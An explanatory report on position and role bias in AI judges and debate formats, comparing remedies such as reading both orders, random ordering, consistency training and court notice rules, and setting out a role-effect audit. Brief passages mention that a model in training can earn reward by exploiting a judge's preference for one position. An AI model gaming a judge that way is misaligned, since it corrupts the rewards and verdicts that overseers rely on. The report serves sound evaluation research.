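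Even if AI systems one day have interests that matter morally, as some philosophers think they might, a model would not necessarily have an interest in winning a particular debate or benefit from equal speaking time. The people with something at stake are those who will rely on the answer or on the model the debate helps train.

Equal position in these debates is therefore a means to accuracy, and designers can give it up when an unequal procedure is more accurate. Suppose one debate format picks the correct side 95% of the time when that side has the better role and 60% when it has the worse one, while a format in which roles make no difference is right 65% of the time. If the correct side is equally likely to hold either role, the unequal format is right 77.5% of the time, so it is better for checking answers. In a dispute between people, a homeowner with a good case who was assigned the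 worse role could object that the unequal format lowered their chance of winning by five percentage points to raise other people's by thirty.

Accuracy still gives designers a strong reason to look for role effects, because training can reward a model for exploiting a judge's preference for one role.

Who has a claim to equal treatment depends on whom the verdict affects, not on whether the speakers are machines. If a builder and a homeowner each send an AI agent to argue their case, the builder and the homeowner have that claim, but the agents do not.

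## Methods for equalising position

Most measures for equalising position remove one advantage and leave the others in place. A platform that reads two statements in both orders corrects for the effect of their order, but does not help a homeowner who never heard about the case.

### Reading both orders

Suppose an AI judge compares a builder's statement with a homeowner's, and picks the first text 70% of the time when the two are equally good. A common model treats merit and position as amounts that add up on the scale of *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of winning. On this scale, a 70% preference for the first text is a shift of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply the model to 21 LLM judges:

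log-odds that the builder wins = builder's merit − homeowner's merit ± position shift.

The sign is plus when the builder comes first and minus when the builder comes second. The table shows the results for a builder whose case is better by 0.5.

| | Log-odds | Builder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Builder first | 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.35 | 79% |
| Builder second | 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35 | 41% |
| Average of the two chances | | 60% |
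| Judge without position bias | 0.5 | 62% |

Averaging the results from both orders removes the 38-point gap between them but slightly understates the builder's advantage. The error grows with the judge's bias toward the first text. If the judge picked the first of two equal texts 95% of the time, the builder would win 97% of the time when first and 8% when second. The average would be 52%, so having the better case would barely raise the builder's average win rate.

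Cai and colleagues avoid this by estimating the position shift and subtracting it. For a single pair read in both orders, this amounts to averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages, which gives log-odds of (1.35 − 0.35)/2 = 0.5, or the correct 62%. The method requires probabilities, or enough verdicts to estimate them. A platform could also estimate the shift from past cases and subtract it from new ones, so the judge would read each new case only once. But position bias varies with the type of case, so a shift estimated from construction disputes might be wrong for rent disputes.

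The position of shared material in the file can also bias a judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, judges usually favoured the summary next to the original article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in 52% of pairs even after the two were swapped, compared with only 7% when the article came after them. The position of a contract that both parties rely on might have the same effect in a dispute, so a platform that changes its template should measure the bias again.

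### What to do with a split verdict

Many judges return only a winner, so reading a case in both orders produces two verdicts that may conflict. If the two readings in the example vary independently, the builder wins both 33% of the time, the homeowner wins both 12% of the time, and the verdicts split in the remaining 55%, where the outcome depends on the rule for splits.

One rule is to toss a coin. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree and otherwise picks a side at random. The builder then wins

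33% + ½ × 55% ≈ 60%.

Reading the file twice, once in each order, and tossing a coin when the readings disagree gives the builder exactly the same chance of winning as reading it once in a random order. This method is therefore no more accurate, but the second reading shows which cases depend on the order, so the platform can send them to a human arbitrator. When both readings agree, the builder wins 73% of the time.

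A platform might instead treat a split as a failure to prove the claim. In the example, the builder would then win 33% of the time as claimant and 88% as respondent. A measure meant to remove the effect of page order would therefore give respondents a large advantage.

A third rule is to call every split a tie. Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested this with five judges. The rule raised agreement with human raters by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. When one answer is better and the verdicts split, one of the two orders must have picked the better answer, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. Calling these pairs ties is therefore always wrong, while a single reading would have been right in about half of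 them.

Better instructions can reduce splits. When Soumik combined both-order reading with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on the ordinary pairs fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. It agreed with people 69.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a single reading with a basic prompt.

Degrees of preference can also settle a split. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores a verdict from +2, if the first text is much better, to −2, if the second is much better. Let *q* be the judge's preference for the builder and *b* its preference for the first position. The score is *q* + *b* when the builder comes first and −*q* + *b* when the homeowner does, so

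*q* = (builder-first score − homeowner-first score)/2,

*b* = (builder-first score + homeowner-first score)/2.

Suppose the judge rates the builder's statement much better when it comes first (+2) and the homeowner's slightly better when that comes first (+1). The two verdicts favour different parties, but together they show a weak preference for the builder (*q* = 0.5) and a strong one for the first position (*b* = 1.5). The calculation assumes that the five possible verdicts are equally spaced, and it can go wrong near the ends of the scale because a judge that already answers +2 cannot go any higher.

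Another method is to let the judge answer "equal". *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* combined this option with a preliminary step in which the judge analysed the summaries on each criterion. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either change. But the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and answered "equal" both times in 51% to 67%. That many ties may be acceptable when ranking summaries, but a dispute like the one over the builder's $8,000 still needs a decision.

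Merely offering an "equal" option can also increase disagreement between orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", but its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% in one layout of a simple comparison when the option was available.

All these rules except the coin toss for a single reading require the judge to read each case twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* suggests a way to avoid some of the second readings. A simple classifier that examined a judge's internal activity during one reading could predict whether the verdict would change in the other order, better than chance and better than methods without that information. A platform could then reserve the second reading for doubtful cases, but only if it had access to the model's internal activity.

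### Tossing a coin for the order

Choosing the order by coin toss takes almost no effort and favours neither side beforehand. In the worked example, the builder has a 60% chance of winning before the toss, whoever filed, and either a 79% or a 41% chance after it, depending on the result. A building firm with hundreds of disputes will win about half of its tosses, but a homeowner with one dispute has no later case to make up for a lost toss.

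The argument for random order is stronger in training, where a model receives thousands of verdicts and no single one matters much. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order of the two responses whenever it collects rewards. In the same study, changing the order moved the score of one judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on a test of instruction-following. Randomisation prevents a model from earning reward just by always appearing in the favoured position, though individual rewards remain noisy.

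### Training a judge to be consistent

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the judge itself. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers, one good and one bad. In one version, the judge saw each pair in both orders and earned a reward only if it picked the better answer both times. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter judge performed on a test with known correct answers.

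| Training | Verdict changed with the order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Both orders, with a reward only if both verdicts were right | 28.7% | 43.9% |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference compared with showing it one at random. Rewarding it for being right in both orders did help, but more than a quarter of the verdicts still depended on the order. A larger judge with 70 billion parameters, trained on both orders without that reward, changed its verdict in 21.9% of pairs when the order was swapped.

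Whitehouse and colleagues had more success with an 8-billion-parameter judge that scored one answer at a time. It gave the better answer the higher score in 53.8% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 9.4%. Scoring answers separately prevents their order from affecting the scores, but the order of the items in the rubric can still affect them.

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links the two orders more closely. It uses a type of reinforcement learning that collects several verdicts on the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a judge always picks the first text, so it is always right in one order and always wrong in the other. If the algorithm compares verdicts only within each order, they all receive the same reward and the judge learns nothing. If it also compares them across the two orders, the average reward is one half, so training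 makes the right verdicts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge became more consistent on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of answers. The share of pairs with the same winner in both orders rose from 68.9% to 81.1%, and the share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 49.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary training on both orders took twice as long and reached 77.7% and 51.7%. But the new judge did worse on some other tasks. Its score on a test of helpful and harmless chat answers fell from 83.3% to 77.8%.

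In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a judge on pairs that vary in order, length and formatting but not in meaning. The full training programme raised agreement with human raters from 69.6% to 76.8% on one test. Agreement was still 75.7% without the stage that targets bias from these features, so most of the improvement came from the other stages.

Consistency alone is a weak goal, because a judge that always picks the longer text is perfectly consistent. *J1* and *J4R* avoid this problem by making rewards depend on correct verdicts, but this limits training to questions where developers know, or can construct, the better answer. Developers rarely have such an answer for disputes between a builder and a homeowner.

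### Telling the judge to ignore position

The easiest measure is to tell the model to avoid position bias, but this can make the bias worse. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which models acting as judges chose between two options. Across eight models, the judges picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the options were labelled (A) and (B), an instruction to "avoid any position biases" raised the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. The instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, the judge chose option A only 26.6% of the time after receiving such an instruction.

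Abstract labels such as "ID_123" worked better, reducing the bias by four to seven points, but a clear preference often remained. The tests used models from around 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. Padolsey advises testing every part of a prompt, including any instruction meant to reduce bias, and this advice does not depend on the figures.

### Equal turns in a debate

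Swapping texts works only if the parties wrote them independently. Suppose the homeowner has read the builder's statement and writes, "The builder blames the old pipe, but this photograph shows the new joint dripping." The platform can print this reply first, but the builder has still had no chance to answer the photograph. In a longer debate, every speech depends on all the earlier ones. In the teams studied by Xu, Hooi and Qiao, for example, each model responded to every message available at its turn. A different speaking order would have produced a different conversation, so the only remedy is to hold the debate again.

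*Simultaneous turns*, which Carro and colleagues used in 2026, remove the second speaker's extra reply but leave both final statements unanswered. The judge still has to read one side first, but reading the transcript in both orders can correct for this because neither side replies to the other within a round.

Changing the format can also affect which debater wins. Carro and colleagues (2025) compared the persuasiveness of four models in sequential and simultaneous debates. GPT-4o did considerably better in simultaneous debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in sequential ones, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed little. Some models may be better at replying and others at making a case without a reply, so a format with equal turns can still favour one skill over the other.

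*Alternating openers* still lets debaters reply to each other. They argue the same question twice, each opening once, and the designer averages the judge's two verdicts. This doubles the work of both debating and judging, and the second debater still has an advantage within each debate. With more debaters, the number of possible orders grows quickly. Bandaru and colleagues could test all six orders of three agents, but five agents would have 120. A designer can instead rotate five agents through five orders so that each speaks once in every position, although this does not test every combination of neighbours. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) shuffles the order of turns, which takes even less work but leaves more to chance.

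An *extra reply* lets the first speaker answer the second. It improved training with a weak judge in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' mathematics debates, but it gives the last word to the side that opened. A rule against new points in the final reply limits this advantage if someone enforces it. *Length limits* stop a side from winning just by saying more, though they can cut short a necessary explanation. Carro and colleagues also used length limits to keep human judges' attention.

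### Notice, evidence and consent in disputes

Equal turns can help a respondent only if they know about the case. Temple Law School found that people who asked a Philadelphia court to reopen a default judgment most often said they had not received proper notice. Some also said the debt collector had told them they did not need to attend.

Texas Appleseed (2024), an advocacy group, designed a plain-language packet of letters for people sued over debts and tested it on 30 participants in an imaginary lawsuit. The packet helped them understand the case, but this doesn't show that it would bring more people to court, since real defendants may be afraid, busy or living at another address. The randomised trials by Danser and colleagues are stronger evidence that contact can change behaviour, because reminders in those trials led more people to resolve real traffic citations.

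Notice also does little if responding is difficult. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How paperwork prevents consumers from participating in lawsuits* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of Californians sued over debts file the written answer that reduces their risk of a default judgment. Filing costs at least $225 unless the court waives the fee. Only four American states let defendants in all debt cases come to court without filing an answer. The consulting firm January Advisors projected that between 5,000 and 12,400 more people would take part in their cases if California did the same. The projection comes from a statistical model rather than an experiment. The model uses data from two places where the plaintiff chooses between a court that requires a written answer and one that does not, so part of the difference between the courts might come from which cases collectors send to each.

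Courts can also protect people who stay silent by *checking the evidence before a default judgment*. The National Center for State Courts' *Debt Collection Reform Implementation Toolkit* describes rules that make the plaintiff prove the debt when filing, and others that require more documents or a closer review before a default judgment. According to the Debt Collection Lab, a 2013 California law sets the minimum documentation that companies that buy debts need before they can collect, sue or seek a default judgment.

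Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California* compared cases brought by these companies and other third-party creditors with cases brought by the original lenders. After the law, the default rate in third-party cases fell by seven percentage points relative to the rate in original lenders' cases. The average across all cases was 49%. Third-party cases took ten weeks longer to reach a judgment. Defendants were not significantly more likely to respond, but the law seems to have made those who didn't respond less likely to lose by default. The default rates alone do not show how many of the avoided judgments would have been wrong.

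*Consent to the forum* limits the claimant's power to choose who decides. The American Arbitration Association's AI service requires it, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. The claimant still controls the timing and framing of the case. Consent also protects respondents only to the extent that they understand the choice, and a homeowner who has never seen either process has little basis for choosing.

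*Review of AI summaries* gives both sides a chance to correct the record. The American Arbitration Association, whose AI service includes this step, calls the parties the first level of human oversight. The parties should catch a missing photograph or a wrong date, but they never see the analysis or the draft award, so they cannot correct mistakes there. The association could test the review by planting errors in the summaries of mock cases and counting how many the parties find. Lawyers would probably find more errors than people who represent themselves, in which case the same right of review would help parties with lawyers more.

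*Equal rights to simulate* would reduce the advantage of rehearsal. Either party can already use the American Arbitration Association's simulator. A stronger rule, which is only a proposal, would give both sides the same number of free trial runs after they have exchanged statements. It would not stop the builder from rehearsing before filing or on another company's model, and it might encourage both sides to tailor what they write to the AI judge.

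### The measures compared

| Measure | Advantage it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading both orders | Place on the page | Speaking order, filing, access, split verdicts | Twice the judging | Tested, with mixed effects on accuracy |
| Random page order | Predictable gain from a fixed place | Luck in each case | Almost none | Fair in advance by design, used in training |
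| Training for consistency | Part of position bias | Many reversals | Training, losses on some other tasks | Tested on small judges |
| Scoring texts separately | Order of the two texts | Ties, order of the rubric | Less direct comparison | Tested |
| Instruction to ignore position | None reliably | Position bias, sometimes larger | Almost none | Tested, can backfire |
| Abstract labels | Part of the preference for a label or place | Much of the bias | Almost none | Tested |
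| Simultaneous turns | Second speaker's extra reply | Unanswered final statements, page order | Fewer replies | Tested, no clear change in accuracy |
| Alternating openers | Average gain from one speaking position | Gain within each debate | Twice the debating | Used in experiments |
| Extra reply | Critic's last word | Last word for the opener | Longer cases | Tested in training |
| Length limits | Gain from volume | Skill at brief argument | Lost explanations | Tested in training |
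| Better notice | Wins against people who did not know | Cost and difficulty of responding | Delivery and reminders | Reminders tested in trials, letters in an imaginary case |
| No written answer required | Wins through paperwork | Framing, legal skill | More hearings | Projected from a model |
| Evidence before a default | Wins on undocumented claims | Silence of the respondent | Ten weeks' delay in California | Tested by comparing groups of cases |
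| Consent to the forum | Claimant's choice of decider | Timing, framing, unequal information | Fewer cases | In use, effect not measured |
| Review of AI summaries | Errors in the record | Errors in the analysis or draft | Time | In use, effect not measured |
| Equal rights to simulate | Extra rehearsal | Skill, private practice elsewhere | Computing | Proposed |

### An audit for role effects

A designer can find out whether these measures work on a particular system by holding the cases fixed and changing the roles.

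1. Collect disputes like those the system will decide, including close ones, and record the right outcome where experts can establish it.
2. Decide at random which party files, which speaks first and which appears first on the page. Vary the three separately, so that the party who files does not always speak first as well.
3. If the parties wrote independently, have the judge read the same texts in both orders. If they replied to each other, run the exchange again with the roles reversed.
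4. Repeat some readings without changing anything, to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance.
5. For each role, calculate how often its holder wins, and how often the judge is right when the party with the better case holds it.
6. Apply a remedy, then repeat the audit on new cases.

Step 1 matters because an easy test can miss position bias. When Soumik gave judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, none favoured a position by more than four percentage points. But when the answers differed, many verdicts still changed when their order was swapped.

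Step 2 should include both versions of each dispute where possible. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* balanced speaking order across its debates, so that order was unrelated to which side was correct. In an audit with only a few disputes, this may not be enough, because the disputes in which the correct side opens could happen to be easier. Reversing the roles within each dispute removes that possibility.

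Step 5 needs both measurements because a role can change who wins without changing overall accuracy.

The number of cases an audit needs depends on the smallest effect the designer wants to detect. The table uses the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% *power*, meaning that an effect of the given size would produce a significant result in four out of five audits. Without a role effect, each role would win 50% of the time.

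| True win rate of the favoured role | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 50 |

An audit of 100 disputes has 80% power to detect an advantage for one role only if that role wins at least about 64% of the time, so finding no advantage is weak evidence that none exists.

The judgements also have to be independent. If the judge reads the same dispute ten times in the same order, the ten verdicts share whatever is unusual about that dispute. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, each verdict adds so little that the designer would need

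780 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2,900

judgements, from about 290 disputes.

Reading each dispute in both orders uses the data better because the designer can concentrate on the splits, where the verdict changes with the order. Suppose a judge reads 400 disputes twice and the verdicts split in 100 of them, with the first text winning both times in 65 and the second in 35. The first text wins only 53.75% of all 800 readings, which looks like a small lean. But if the judge had no lean, the splits would divide at least as unevenly as 65 to 35 less than 1% of the time.

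The same result means that page order decided a quarter of the disputes, so the audit should report the share of splits as well as the average lean. It should also state the exact model version and prompt, because changing either can bring back an effect that an earlier audit ruled out.
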